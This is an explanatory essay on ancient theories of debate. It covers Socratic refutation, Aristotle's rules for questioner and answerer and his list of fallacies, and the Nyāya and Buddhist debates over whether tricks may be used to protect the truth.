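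Some scholars doubt that Socratic refutation poses a special problem. Brickhouse and Smith eventually concluded that "the Socratic elenchus" is an invention of modern scholarship, and that Socrates argues as anyone does who tries to argue well. According to O'Connor's review of the 2002 collection *Does Socrates Have a Method?*, most of its essays agree that he has no single method. If these scholars are right, the question of what supports the premises remains, but it applies to arguments in general.

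### What do many refutations add?

Before reaching that conclusion, Brickhouse and Smith had proposed in 1991 that repeated refutations give Socrates evidence that a single one can't. When people discover a conflict among their beliefs, they tend to keep the ones they hold most deeply. If person after person gives up the view that opposes Socrates', he has inductive evidence that people's deepest moral beliefs agree with his. Brickhouse and Smith recognized that the elenchus would make someone a worse man if his deepest beliefs were wrong. They think Socrates trusts people's deepest beliefs partly because of his past conversations and partly because he believes a god has given him his mission.

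People who agree about their deep beliefs could still be wrong. Surviving questioning counts in favour of a thesis only if a false thesis would probably have failed. Suppose a true thesis always survives, while a false one has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each conversation. A false thesis then has about an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten independent conversations, so survival multiplies the odds that the thesis is true by about nine. But if all ten conversations repeat the same test, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.25. A false thesis that is consistent with everything the participants believe will survive any number of conversations, just as a respondent can defend something false and still win a game that tests only consistency.

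In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates says that to test his beliefs well, a person needs knowledge, good will and frankness, and that Gorgias and Polus were too modest to be frank. He says that if Callicles agrees with him, they will have reached the truth. Callicles eventually agrees, but mostly to end the conversation, so by Socrates' own standard his agreement is weak evidence of truth.

The record that Socrates appeals to also has a weakness that more conversations of the same kind can't remove. If fifty Athenians concede that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it, and he uses that premise to refute them all, Callicles' objection applies to every refutation. Socrates would learn almost nothing from a fifty-first person who made the same concession. He would learn more from someone who rejected the premise without embarrassment and stayed to answer his questions.

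## What rules did Aristotle give the questioner and the answerer?

Aristotle (384–322 BCE), who studied under Plato, turned this kind of questioning into a game with rules, which he described in a handbook, the *Topics*. He dealt with cheating in a sequel, *On Sophistical Refutations*. Socrates had asked people to say what they believed, but Aristotle's answerer may defend a thesis he thinks false. A defeat therefore need not show that the answerer's own beliefs conflict.

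The *Topics* lists three uses for this skill. It trains people to argue, it helps in discussions with ordinary people, whose minds one can change by starting from their opinions, and it helps the philosophical sciences, because working through the difficulties on both sides of a question makes the truth easier to see. Dow (2021), in *Dialectic, Persuasion and Science in Aristotle*, argues that the first two uses get their value from inquiry. Robin Smith had compared the training game to fencing, which people can enjoy without thinking of a real sword fight. Dow thinks it is closer to a footballer's dribbling practice, because people playing the game work on the same merits and faults that matter in serious argument.

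### How the game works

A game starts with a problem, such as "Is 'two-footed land animal' the definition of human being, or not?" The answerer picks a side, which becomes his thesis, and the questioner has to derive the opposite. *The Dialectical Syllogism in Aristotle's Topics* (Mendonça, 2023) describes the rules for both. The questioner asks yes-or-no questions and can use as premises only what the answerer grants. The answerer has to accept whatever follows from his earlier answers. If he rejects a premise, the questioner can ask him for an objection. The answerer may also ask what an unclear question means, which the brothers in the *Euthydemus* treated as dodging.

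The questioner should draw his premises from *endoxa*, the accepted opinions that seem true to everyone, to most people, or to the wise (all of them, most of them, or the most famous). Aristotle adds in the *Topics* that nobody in his senses would propose a premise that no one holds, or make a problem of something obvious to everybody. Mendonça points out that the definition requires only that an opinion be accepted by one of these groups, so a false opinion can qualify. The wise often disagree with the majority and with one another, so a questioner can often find accepted opinions against either side of a problem.

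It can also be hard to say what people accept. In *On Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle observes that people say they would rather die nobly than live in pleasure but want the opposite. A tricky questioner can use this gap to embarrass any answerer. If the answerer defends what people want, the questioner leads him towards what they profess, and vice versa. One of Aristotle's examples is whether it is better to suffer injustice or to do it, the question on which Socrates defeated Polus.

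### When should the answerer say yes?

Before giving his rules for answering, Aristotle says he will have to work out for himself what the answerer should grant when people argue in order to examine a question, because there are "as yet no articulate rules" for such discussions. He contrasts them with teaching, where the learner should always say what he thinks, and with competition, where the questioner tries to look as if he is getting somewhere and the answerer tries to look unaffected. Plato had already written about how a questioner should treat an answerer, so the gap was narrower than Aristotle's remark may suggest.

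Aristotle's rules depend on how widely people accept the thesis. The questioner must prove the opposite of the thesis, so his conclusion is unpopular when the thesis is popular, and vice versa.

| The answerer's thesis | The questioner's conclusion | What the answerer should grant |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted | Generally rejected | Every accepted opinion, and any rejected opinion that people reject less than the conclusion |
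| Generally rejected | Generally accepted | Only opinions that people accept more than the conclusion |
| Neither | Neither | Whatever seems true, and any other opinion that people accept more than the conclusion |

The three rows amount to one rule, that the answerer should grant a premise only if it is more acceptable than the conclusion the questioner wants. Aristotle's reason is that a good argument uses something more familiar to make something less familiar credible. A premise that people find harder to believe than the conclusion gives them no reason to believe the conclusion.

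Suppose the problem is whether a city should choose its officials by lot, as Athens did for most offices, and the answerer says it should. We can score opinions from −10 (everyone rejects them) to 10 (everyone accepts them). Let the thesis score 6 and the questioner's conclusion, that a city should not use lots, score −6. The scores and the debate are invented, except for the pilot and the charioteer, who come from the *Topics*.

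1. Is the pilot who has knowledge the best pilot? Yes.
2. Is the same true of charioteers? Yes.
3. In general, then, is the person who has knowledge of something the best at it? Yes.
4. Is there such a thing as knowledge of governing? Yes.
5. Should a city choose officials only by a method that picks out the people who are best at governing? Yes.
6. Does drawing lots pick out the people who know how to govern? No.

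It follows that a city should not choose its officials by lot, and the answerer has lost.

The answerer could have objected to question 3, which moves from particular cases to a universal claim, a step Aristotle calls induction. In another chapter of the *Topics*, Aristotle says that an answerer who has granted the cases should look for a counterexample, and that he is ill-tempered and wrecks the reasoning if he refuses the universal without a counterexample or a counter-argument. Here the answerer might mention a surgeon who knows more than anyone else but whose hands shake. The questioner would then have to narrow his claim. Questions 4 and 5 are more doubtful. Many Athenians may have thought that any citizen could govern, so these premises might score −2 and −1. Both scores are still well above −6, so the answerer should grant both premises.

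Now suppose the answerer takes the other side, so the questioner has to prove that a city should use lots, which scores 6. He asks whether every citizen knows enough to govern, a premise that scores 3. Most of the audience agrees with it, but the answerer should refuse it because it is less acceptable than the conclusion. The rule thus requires more concessions from someone defending a popular view than from someone defending an unpopular one, who can refuse premises that most people believe. This stops a questioner from winning just by repeating what the audience already thinks. It doesn't correct an error that everyone shares, because the answerer always has to grant a false premise that scores 10.

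The answerer sometimes uses a standard other than general opinion. If he alone holds the thesis, he goes by what he himself finds acceptable. If he is defending someone else's view, he answers as that person would. For example, Aristotle says that someone defending Heraclitus' claim that good and evil are the same should refuse to grant that contraries can't belong to the same thing at the same time. He should refuse even though he believes it, because Heraclitus would have to.

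### Who is to blame when an argument fails?

An answerer can follow all these rules and still lose. The *Topics* says that a good questioner makes the answerer state the most extravagant claims that follow from his thesis, while a good answerer makes it appear that the thesis is responsible for them, rather than himself. Aristotle distinguishes the mistake of taking up a bad position from the mistake of defending it badly. He advises the answerer to avoid the first by trying to attack the thesis himself before the debate starts.

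Aristotle also protects the questioner from unfair blame. A good argument depends on both participants, and an answerer who refuses obvious premises can leave the questioner with only bad ones. So in the *Topics*, Aristotle separates criticism of an argument from criticism of the person who made it. An argument is faulty in itself if, for example, no conclusion follows, the conclusion has nothing to do with the thesis, or the premises are less credible than what they are supposed to support. Even then, the questioner may have argued as well as anyone could against that answerer.

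Aristotle blames a questioner or answerer who spoils their shared work, on the principle that "a man who hinders the common business is a bad partner". Questioners do this by asking contentious questions, and answerers do it by withholding obvious answers or refusing to see the point of a question. He says people who argue only to win have no common business, because they can't both win.

Judging how well someone argued separately from who won is probably Aristotle's best idea for making defeat bearable, because it gives an answerer less to gain by obstructing a sound refutation. But somebody has to do the judging, and Aristotle gives the game no umpire. He also often describes success in terms of appearances. An answerer who grants the right things will "probably be thought" to have argued well enough, but people might think the same of a clever obstructer.

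### Hiding where the questions lead

Aristotle also gives the questioner advice that sounds much less cooperative. Suppose the questioner needs the answerer to grant that the same knowledge covers both contraries in a pair, so that whoever understands health also understands disease. In book VIII of the *Topics*, Aristotle tells the questioner to ask about opposites instead. Contraries are one kind of opposite, so if the answerer says yes, he has granted the premise without noticing how it will be used.

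Aristotle also tells the questioner to mix up questions that belong to different lines of argument and to keep the intermediate conclusions to himself. The questioner should sometimes object to his own case, because people are less guarded with someone who seems impartial. He should usually ask last for what he wants most, but he should ask for it first when the answerer thinks he is clever at answering, because such people agree readily at the start and quibble at the end. He can also add material that the argument doesn't need, so that a fallacy is harder to find among the details.

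Aristotle thinks the questioner must hide his plan because he has an opponent, but admits that this concealment serves only the contest. A philosopher working alone wants premises as close to the conclusion as possible and doesn't care that an opponent would see where they lead.

Some of the advice is easier to defend. An answerer who sees the conclusion coming may refuse a premise that he believes. Aristotle says he is more likely to say what he thinks if he can't tell which answer the questioner needs. Asking about opposites can therefore produce a more honest answer than asking about contraries. The padding can't be defended this way, because it is meant to keep the answerer from noticing a mistake.

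### Testing, fallacies and foul play

*On Sophistical Refutations* begins by sorting arguments between two people into four kinds:

- **Didactic** arguments start from the principles of a particular subject, which the learner takes on trust.
- **Dialectical** arguments start from accepted opinions and lead to the contradictory of a thesis.
- **Examination** arguments, or peirastic from the Greek for testing, start from premises that the answerer accepts and that anyone who claims to know the subject must know.
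- **Contentious** arguments, Aristotle's word for which is "eristic", start from premises that only seem to be accepted opinions, or only seem to reach their conclusion.

Testing is useful because an ignorant person can do it. A passenger who has never steered a ship can ask a self-styled pilot whether a loaded ship sits lower in the water than an empty one. Many people who can't navigate know that it does, so a right answer proves very little, but a wrong answer shows that he isn't a pilot. Aristotle says sophistical refutations fail as tests because they work on experts too, so they don't show whether the answerer is ignorant. The brothers' refutations of Cleinias failed in the same way.

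Aristotle lists thirteen fallacies. Six depend on language: ambiguous words, ambiguous sentences, wrongly combining words, wrongly separating them, changing a word's accent, and misleading grammatical form. The other seven are treating what is true of a thing as true of its incidental attributes, dropping a qualification, misunderstanding what a refutation is, reversing a consequence, assuming the point at issue, blaming a contradiction on a premise that didn't cause it, and asking several questions as if they were one.

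"A man can walk while sitting" illustrates wrong combination. A seated man has the power to walk, so the sentence is true if "while sitting" describes when he has that power. If we combine the words, the sentence means that he can do both at once, which is false. Aristotle's example of a reversed consequence is a speaker who argues that a man is an adulterer because he dresses smartly and wanders about at night. Adulterers may do these things, but so do many innocent people.

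Aristotle argues that all thirteen fallacies come from ignoring some part of the definition of a refutation. A real refutation contradicts the same thing the answerer asserted, in the same respect, relation, manner and time. It follows necessarily from what he granted, and it doesn't assume the point to be proved. An answerer can check an argument against each of these conditions. If Vlastos was right about Socrates' argument against Polus, it failed the condition about relation, because Socrates changed the people to whom wrongdoing was supposed to be painful.

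Aristotle compares contentious argument, or eristic, to fouls in athletics, and calls it "foul fighting in disputation". People determined to win by any means "snatch at everything". He calls those who argue this way to win contentious, and those who do it for a reputation that brings in money sophists, though both use the same arguments. Some of the fouls have little to do with logic, as when questioners speak so fast or at such length that the answerer can't keep up, make him angry, or claim to have proved a conclusion when they have proved nothing. Aristotle reports that these methods had become less effective. Answerers now asked what a question had to do with the subject, and they added corrections to a "yes" or "no" when the question was badly put.

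George Grote objected to this distinction between sophist and dialectician, as he did to Plato's. In *Sophistici Elenchi*, a chapter on Aristotle's treatise, Grote says that both players in a good debate must be eager to win, so wanting to win can't be what distinguishes a cheat. He also thinks it a mistake to treat fallacies as traps that dishonest people lay, because people reason badly in ordinary conversation without meaning to deceive anyone, and a cheat only exploits those weaknesses. Aristotle partly agrees. He says that questioners themselves often fail to notice a false cause, and that someone whom others easily fool will probably fool himself when he thinks alone. Grote's point shows that the list of fallacies is more useful than the explanation of who commits them, since an answerer can check whether a conclusion follows without knowing why the questioner drew it.

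### Does the game drive questioners to cheat?

The philosopher David Merry argues that questioners are driven to use fallacies because they can't choose their conclusion. The answerer chooses a thesis, and the questioner has to argue for the opposite, even if the thesis is true. A philosopher working alone can change his mind when the argument goes badly, but a questioner who does so loses.

The *Topics* supports much of this. Aristotle says that when somebody proposes something true, the dialectician "is compelled to demolish it" and needs false premises to do so. Using them need not be fallacious, because a valid argument can start from a false opinion that people accept. But the answerer should refuse any premise less acceptable than the conclusion, and on some subjects the accepted opinions may contain nothing the questioner can use. The questioner then has to give up or cheat. Elsewhere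 in the *Topics*, Aristotle explains how to exploit an ambiguity that the answerer has missed, but says dialecticians should avoid doing this unless they can't discuss the subject in any other way, which is close to Merry's diagnosis.

The pressure must depend on the subject. In ethics, where accepted opinions conflict, an honest questioner can usually find something to say for either side. Where the accepted opinions are all true, no valid argument from them leads to a falsehood, so any questioner who wins against a true thesis has cheated or made a mistake.

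In *The Implicit Commitment to Truth in Dialectical Games*, Kapantais and Karamanolis agree with the scholar Jacques Brunschwig that the players need have no "serious concern for truth" about the thesis, but they argue that the players must accept that some things follow from others. They distinguish "naked" questions, which ask whether something is so, from "sequitur" questions, which ask whether it follows from what the answerer has already granted. If the questioner could ask only naked questions, the answerer would need only a good memory. Having said that the soul is immortal, he would say no whenever he was asked whether it is mortal, and he would never lose. The questioner can win only if the answerer may have to accept an unwelcome conclusion because it follows from his own answers. By agreeing to play, both admit that this could happen. Kapantais and Karamanolis call this admission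 an implicit commitment to truth, because in a valid argument true premises guarantee a true conclusion.

Kapantais and Karamanolis are right that the game would be pointless unless the players agreed that there are valid arguments. But this agreement commits them to less than the word "truth" suggests, because it leaves open whether the argument in front of them is valid. Kapantais and Karamanolis themselves say that a questioner who persuades the answerer that a bad inference is good still wins. A questioner in Merry's position can therefore accept everything they say about validity and still use a fallacy. The agreement helps an answerer who spots the fallacy, because he can appeal to a standard that the questioner has already accepted. If he doesn't spot it, he loses, because under these rules only his own acceptance of the inference counts.

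## Why did the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy permit debating to win?

The Nyāya philosophers of India permitted tricks in some debates because they thought people who know the truth sometimes have to protect it from opponents who argue dishonestly. They agreed that these tricks, which were similar to the fallacies Aristotle described, were faults. Aristotle's rules also let a questioner win with a fallacy that the answerer misses, but he regarded this as a foul. The founding text of the Nyāya school, the *Nyāya-sūtra*, is a collection of very brief statements that later members explained in long commentaries. Phillips (2025), in *Nyāya Sūtra*, dates the text to about 150 CE and translates *nyāya* as "critical reasoning".

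### Caraka's advice to physicians

One of the earliest detailed Indian accounts of debate comes from a medical handbook, the *Caraka-saṃhitā*. Its editor, Caraka, advises physicians to discuss medicine with one another because discussion removes doubts, sharpens their skill in argument and spreads their reputation. They may also learn a teacher's secret knowledge, which he reveals to a devoted pupil little by little but may blurt out all at once in a heated debate because he wants to win.

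Caraka separates friendly discussion from hostile discussion. Friendly discussion suits a partner who is knowledgeable, even-tempered and open to persuasion. According to the Shree Gulabkunverba Ayurvedic Society's *Charaka Samhita (English translation)* (1949), a physician should "talk confidingly" with such a person, and should neither fear losing nor gloat if he wins.

Caraka advises a debater to compare his own learning, memory and eloquence with his opponent's before a hostile discussion, and to find out who will be listening. The debater should never argue in front of people who are already against him. Caraka also advises against taking on a superior opponent, though he reports that some authorities allow it. He warns that hostile debate enrages some people, and that "there is nothing that an enraged man may not do or say".

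If the opponent is weak and little known, and the audience is ignorant but not unfriendly, Caraka recommends that a physician use long, obscure sentences and ridicule. The physician should give his opponent no chance to speak and can tell him to go away and study for another year. The physician can also arrange beforehand for the audience to pick a text he knows well, then announce that he leaves the choice of subject to them.

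Physicians competed for patients. Preisendanz (2009), in *Logic, Debate and Epistemology in Ancient Indian Medical Science*, thinks they used such debates to defeat rival schools and quacks. Quacks can kill people, so a good physician had an honourable reason to want to beat one quickly. But the tactics used in these debates work because the audience is ignorant, and a quack could use them just as well against a good physician.

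### The three kinds of debate

Caraka uses the word *vāda* for hostile debate and divides it into *jalpa* and *vitaṇḍā*. The *Nyāya-sūtra* keeps all three words but uses *vāda* for discussion that aims at truth. Keating (2021), in *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse*, translates the definition in statement 1.2.1, which has four elements:

1. **Two people take up a position and its opposite.** Vātsyāyana, who wrote the oldest surviving commentary in the fifth century, explains that they must attribute contradictory properties to the same thing. "The self exists" and "the self does not exist" are opposites in this sense. "The self is eternal" and "knowledge is not eternal" aren't, because they are about different things.
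2. **They argue by means of knowledge and suppositional reasoning.** The means of knowledge include perception and inference. Suppositional reasoning rejects a claim by showing that it conflicts with accepted facts, so it helps people decide between two positions but isn't itself a source of knowledge.
3. **They do not contradict settled claims.** Vātsyāyana takes this to forbid giving a reason that contradicts one's own thesis. Uddyotakara, who wrote a commentary on Vātsyāyana's in the sixth century, thinks it forbids contradicting any doctrine one has accepted.
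4. **They state each inference in five parts.** The standard example is that there is fire on the mountain (thesis), because there is smoke (reason). Where there is smoke there is fire, as in a kitchen (example). The mountain is like the kitchen in this respect (application), so there is fire on it (conclusion).

Statement 1.2.2 defines *jalpa*, or disputation, as discussion with three more ways to support and attack a position. The first is the quibble (*chala*), which attacks a meaning the speaker did not intend, as the brothers do in Plato's *Euthydemus*. The second is the misleading rejoinder (*jāti*), which relies on an irrelevant similarity or difference. The third is the use of points of defeat, most of which are excluded from discussion. Statement 1.2.3 defines *vitaṇḍā*, or wrangling, as disputation in which the opponent does not try to establish his own position.

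| Kind of debate | What the opponent does | Permitted methods | Suitable partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion (*vāda*) | Argues for the opposite thesis | Honest argument | Teachers, pupils, fellow students and other seekers of the highest good who are free from envy |
| Disputation (*jalpa*) | Argues for the opposite thesis | Honest argument and tricks | People who are out to win |
| Wrangling (*vitaṇḍā*) | Only attacks | Honest argument and tricks | People who are out to win |

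Some of these tricks may have been more respectable than they sound. Suppose somebody argues that sound is not eternal because it arises from an effort, as a pot does. His opponent replies that effort sometimes only reveals what was already there, so sound may be eternal. The *Nyāya-sūtra* lists this reply among its rejoinders. Prets (2003), in *Parley, Reason and Rejoinder*, argues that early debaters needed such replies because they made the proponent show that his reason supported his conclusion. If neither side's proof has an obvious flaw, it is hard to see how else the debate could continue. This defence works for rejoinders like the one about sound, but not for deliberately misunderstanding an opponent.

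### A hedge of thorns

The Nyāya school permitted disputation and wrangling because, according to statement 4.2.50, they protect a person's grasp of the truth as a covering of thorny branches protects seedlings.

Nyāya philosophers permitted quibbles to protect well-founded beliefs, as thorns protect a seedling, though they didn't think anybody learns the truth from a quibble. Suppose a student has become convinced, for good reasons, that people have a lasting self, and an opponent gives him an argument against it that he can't answer. He may abandon the belief even though his reasons were good and his teacher could have answered the argument. If somebody on his side makes a quick retort, even a bad one, he may keep the belief long enough to learn what was wrong with the opponent's argument.

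An early Buddhist debate manual that survives only in Chinese uses almost the same comparison as the *Nyāya-sūtra*. Its author says he writes as a farmer plants thorns around mango trees, and that he isn't seeking victory, profit or fame. Sasaki, in *Dharmakīrti's Vādanyāya and the History of Conceptions of Debate in Indian Logic*, concludes that the *Nyāya-sūtra* took the image from this manual or that both took it from an earlier text. In the manual, the thorns stand for an understanding of debate, which keeps people from falling for clever talk. This seems better protection than tricks, because a student who can recognise a quibble can resist it without his teacher.

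The comparison may also have been a way to justify debating techniques the school had inherited. Hugh Nicholson, whose work Keating discusses, thinks that the *Nyāya-sūtra* contains remnants of an older manual for competitive debate, and that later commentators found it increasingly difficult to explain what such techniques had to do with seeking knowledge and liberation.

### Who may use tricks?

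The commentators limited who could debate to win and for what purpose. Vātsyāyana says that disputation and wrangling are for people who seek knowledge of the truth but haven't reached it and still have moral faults. He admits that they argue from a desire to win rather than to know, but says they must do so to defend what their school knows, not for profit, honour or fame. Uddyotakara repeats these restrictions.

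Jayanta Bhaṭṭa, who wrote in Kashmir in the ninth century, also permits a person who has no desire to win to use tricks. The Sanskrit word for such a person is *vītarāga*, "free from passion". The word has religious overtones, because the school hoped to free people from the passions that keep them in the cycle of rebirth. In debate, it describes someone who cares about truth rather than victory. Keating translates Jayanta's definition of discussion as "dispassionate discourse which results in certainty regarding a matter".

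A dispassionate debater can begin with firm opinions. According to Jayanta, two people may enter a discussion certain of their views and start to doubt them halfway through because the other side's arguments are strong. He also says that if someone is briefly lost for words, his partner should not claim victory. If someone makes an accidental mistake, his partner should point it out so that they examine the subject properly, but the discussion can go on.

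Jayanta allows this kind of person to use disputation and wrangling only sometimes, to reassure honest people whom dishonest reasoners have frightened. Bhāsarvajña, a later Nyāya author, adds that people who desire liberation should normally avoid debates for victory, but may take part if someone who wants to win provokes them and they can't get out of it. He compares these debates to thorns that keep "savage animals, such as Buddhists" from eating the sprout of knowledge.

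Vātsyāyana allows tricks to learners who still want to win, while Jayanta and Bhāsarvajña also allow them to people who have overcome that desire and are protecting others. Such a dispassionate debater has a better motive and will probably use tricks less often, but when he does use one, his audience hears the same bad argument it would hear from a vain man.

Jayanta also wrote a comedy about religious debate, *Much Ado About Religion*. Its main character, Saṅkarṣaṇa, is a young man from the Mīmāṃsā school, which interpreted and defended the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures. He spies on some Buddhist monks, is shocked to find them drinking alcohol and eating meat, and trades insults with a monk called Dharmottara. Bystanders agree to act as arbiters if the two men speak correctly and moderately, and avoid quibbles, misleading rejoinders and points of defeat. The men must also have no envy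 in their hearts, no roughness in their words and "no frowning" on their faces.

The arbiters can see a debater frown but can only guess whether he is envious. They are also biased, since they accept the Vedas, as Saṅkarṣaṇa does and the monk doesn't. Keating suggests that Saṅkarṣaṇa appeals to this bias when he says that nobody can establish the monk's claim "along a straight path", because the phrase also implies that the Buddhist path is dishonest. The monk ends up drawing on the ground in silence, and the arbiters treat his silence as an admission of defeat. Jayanta's own theory supports their verdict only if the monk has run out of answers and isn't just briefly lost for words.

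### Dharmakīrti's objection and Vācaspati's reply

The seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti rejected debate for victory altogether. In his treatise on debate, the *Vādanyāya*, he imagines someone saying that good people have to use quibbles to protect the truth. He answers, in Sasaki's translation, that they would then also have to protect it by attacking opponents with "fingernails, an open palm, or weapons", or by setting them on fire.

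Dharmakīrti's other argument is that tricks don't protect the truth. Good people protect it by presenting sound proofs and exposing unsound ones, which makes tricks unnecessary. A debater who does neither has established nothing, however much trouble he has caused his opponent. Dharmakīrti therefore redefines victory so that a proponent wins by explaining the truth for the other person's benefit, and an opponent wins by pointing out a real fault that removes a misunderstanding.

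The argument that tricks establish nothing doesn't fully answer the thorn defence, because Nyāya philosophers claimed only that tricks protect knowledge. The comparison with violence is harder to answer. If protecting a student's belief is enough to justify a bad argument, it's not clear why it wouldn't also justify a slap. A defender can say that a quibble does less harm, but in one respect it may do more. Unlike a slap, a good quibble looks like an argument, so the student may take it for the real reason for his belief and lose the belief when he finds the flaw.

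Vācaspati Miśra, a Nyāya commentator of the ninth or tenth century, replied with the case of a debater who can't think of a sound objection. His opponent, out of arrogance or a desire for money and fame, is using bad arguments to attack the Vedas and the belief in a life after death. The opponent does this in front of powerful people on whom many others depend, so a whole population may suffer if he persuades them. The debater may then use disputation and wrangling to defend the truth, but never for profit or reputation. Sasaki thinks Vācaspati may have adopted some of Dharmakīrti's ideas, including his concern for the good of others. It is less clear whether Vācaspati also gave up the desire to win, because the printed editions of his commentary differ at that point.

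Vācaspati's case is stronger than the original simile because it involves a serious danger and applies only to debaters who have no good argument. But a debater who can't find a sound objection has some reason to suspect there isn't one. Vācaspati can answer that people often know things without being able to defend them on the spot. The Nyāya theory of knowledge supports this answer, because it allows a person to know something without knowing that he knows it. Someone who has seen a fire knows it was there even if a clever lawyer confuses him.

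Even so, the debater can't tell from his own confidence whether he is in that position, because his Buddhist opponent may be just as confident and just as worried about the public. If both schools follow Vācaspati's rule equally often on questions where they contradict each other, at least half of the tricks will protect a falsehood. Using a trick is also risky, because if somebody exposes it, the powerful listeners may conclude that the debater's side has nothing better to offer.

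Malcolm Keating concludes that Vācaspati's position is in tension with other Nyāya commitments in ways that he cannot resolve. The school holds that people should settle doubts using the means of knowledge, and a quibble isn't one of them. Vācaspati says that the compassionate sage who taught the *Nyāya-sūtra* would not teach people how to deceive others. In context he seems to mean deceiving them for worldly gain, but his rule still permits deceiving them for their good. A ruler persuaded by a quibble to respect the Vedas may hold what the school considers a true belief without knowing that it is true.

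### Can someone attack without a thesis?

Wrangling is a separate case, because an opponent could refuse to defend a thesis and still argue honestly. Apart from its permission to use tricks, the definition of wrangling in the *Nyāya-sūtra* fits a careful sceptic who finds every argument on a subject unconvincing. Language Log's *The Notion of "Trolling" in Ancient Sanskrit* compares the wrangler to an internet troll, who opposes whatever the other person says, but this describes only some wranglers.

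Most early Nyāya authors thought that a wrangler has a thesis whether or not he admits it. They reasoned that if he attacks the claim that there is a lasting self, he must think there isn't one. Jayanta says that criticising one position implies the opposite position, just as one hand implies the other, and that the wrangler simply doesn't support his own position. Dharmakīrti rejected wrangling too, because he thought there can be no dispute unless the parties accept something.

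But showing that an argument fails is different from showing that its conclusion is false. If a physician cites three patients who recovered after taking a herb as evidence that it cures fever, a colleague can point out that most fevers pass anyway. She hasn't said that the herb is useless, and she may have no opinion on whether it works.

Śrīharṣa, a twelfth-century philosopher of the Advaita Vedānta school, argued in this way throughout much of his *Khaṇḍana-khaṇḍa-khādya*. He attacked the definitions that Nyāya authors relied on without offering better ones. For example, he objected to defining knowledge as an awareness of how things are, because someone can correctly guess how many shells another person is hiding in his fist without knowing the number. A reader can accept this counterexample without having any definition of knowledge. The Nyāya reply was that nobody can debate without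 accepting that there are means of knowledge. Śrīharṣa answered that the debaters need only agree to follow the same rules of argument. His own philosophy held that reality is a single consciousness, but his objections to the definitions don't depend on it.

Veṅkaṭanātha, a fourteenth-century philosopher, doubted that a wrangler, who criticizes a thesis without defending another, could be dispassionate. Keating reports his argument that a person free from passion would not be satisfied with mere criticism and would want to reach a conviction about how things are. A truth-seeker does hope to reach a conviction eventually, but removing bad arguments is a sensible way to start. At least one early Nyāya philosopher, Sānātani, accepted that a discussion could aim at truth even if one side never stated its position, and Bhāsarvajña also allowed dispassionate debate without a counter-thesis.

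Wrangling gives the attacker an unfair advantage if he secretly holds a thesis, since he can criticise his opponent's view without exposing his own. The brothers in the *Euthydemus* protected themselves in much the same way by refusing to answer questions. Keating suggests that someone who hides his position this way has already shown he is unwilling to cooperate, and so may be more likely to use tricks. That gives his opponent a reason to ask him what he thinks, but if he says he has no view, his opponent still has to answer his criticisms.

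In Jayanta's comedy, Saṅkarṣaṇa wrangles without the tricks that the *Nyāya-sūtra* associates with wrangling. He spends most of his debate attacking the monk's doctrine that everything lasts only for a moment, and he never argues at length for a doctrine of his own. Keating points out that this is wrangling by the school's definition. The arbiters had agreed to listen only to a discussion, but none of them objects.

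## How do Indian and Tibetan rules decide who has lost?

In Jayanta's comedy, the arbiters declare the monk defeated because he has fallen silent. Having no answer is one of twenty-two points of defeat in the *Nyāya-sūtra*, which also describes three kinds of quibble and twenty-four misleading rejoinders. An arbiter who knew these lists could name the fault that lost a debate instead of judging by who seemed to be winning.

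### Three quibbles

A quibble is an objection to something the speaker did not mean. *Futile and False Rejoinders, Sophistical Arguments and Early Indian Logic* (Prets 2001) reports that Caraka and an early Buddhist manual list two kinds, verbal and generalising, and that the *Nyāya-sūtra* adds a figurative kind.

Vātsyāyana illustrates the verbal quibble with a pun. Somebody calls a boy *nava-kambala*, meaning that he has a new blanket. *Nava* also means "nine", so the opponent objects that the boy has one blanket, not nine. A generalising quibble stretches a claim too far. If somebody says that one can expect a Brahmin to be learned, the opponent replies that a Brahmin who never studied must then be learned too. A figurative quibble takes a figure of speech literally. When somebody says that the platforms are shouting, meaning the people on them, the opponent answers that platforms can't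 shout.

Vātsyāyana replies that people use context to tell which meaning a speaker intends, so an objector who picks a different one has to justify his choice. Socrates dealt with the two senses of "learn" in much the same way.

### Were the rejoinders tricks?

The misleading rejoinders are harder to dismiss. Vātsyāyana's example of the simplest one, which Prets sets out in full, concerns whether the self moves. Both sides use the five-part inference the school requires. The opponent's argument mentions ether, an invisible substance thought to fill all space.

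| Part | Proponent | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis | The self moves. | The self does not move. |
| Reason | It is a substance with properties that cause motion. | It is a substance that is present everywhere. |
| Example | A lump of earth has such properties, and it moves. | Ether is present everywhere, and it does not move. |
| Application | The self is like the lump of earth in this respect. | The self is like ether in this respect. |
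| Conclusion | So the self moves. | So the self does not move. |

The opponent then asks for a decisive reason to prefer the proponent's proof to his own. He could also have argued from a difference, by pointing out that a lump of earth has a limited size and the self doesn't.

Prets thinks the many modern scholars who have translated *jāti*, the Sanskrit word for these replies, as "futile" or "false" rejoinder are wrong about the early period. Both proofs about the self have all five parts but they can't both be right, so having the five parts doesn't make a proof good. The early definitions did not explain how to establish that a reason and a conclusion always go together, and the rejoinder attacks that gap. Prets suggests that such attacks pushed Indian logicians to work out what connects a reason to its conclusion.

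Prets also has historical evidence. The early Buddhist manual that compares debate to thorns around mango trees counts twenty of these replies as valid refutations. Caraka's example of a rejoinder is a sensible medical objection. One physician argues that diseases resemble their causes, since ice and cold air produce diseases that feel cold. The other answers that ice and cold air can also produce inflammation and burning sensations. Later Buddhist authors treated these replies as faults that lose a debate. Prets asks why the *Nyāya-sūtra* didn't make each of them a losing fault too, if it considered them simply false.

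Prets admits that some of the twenty-four look like tricks. In one, the opponent says that if the disputed subject resembles the example, the proponent must prove his claim about the example too. Prets defends even this as a fair question about whether the example is relevant. But an opponent who can always demand proof of the example can keep any debate from ending.

The value of a rejoinder depends on the proof it attacks. Suppose a proponent argues that there is fire on a mountain because there is smoke, and the opponent replies that there is no fire because the mountain is a natural feature like a lake, and lakes don't burn. The proponent can answer that smoke doesn't occur without fire, while plenty of natural features burn. The *Nyāya-sūtra* gives a similar answer, that we recognise a cow by what makes it a cow and not by just any resemblance. The reply about ether has the same form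 as the one about the lake, but the proponent who relied on a single lump of earth can't answer it this way. An arbiter therefore can't reject a rejoinder for its form alone.

### Twenty-two ways to lose

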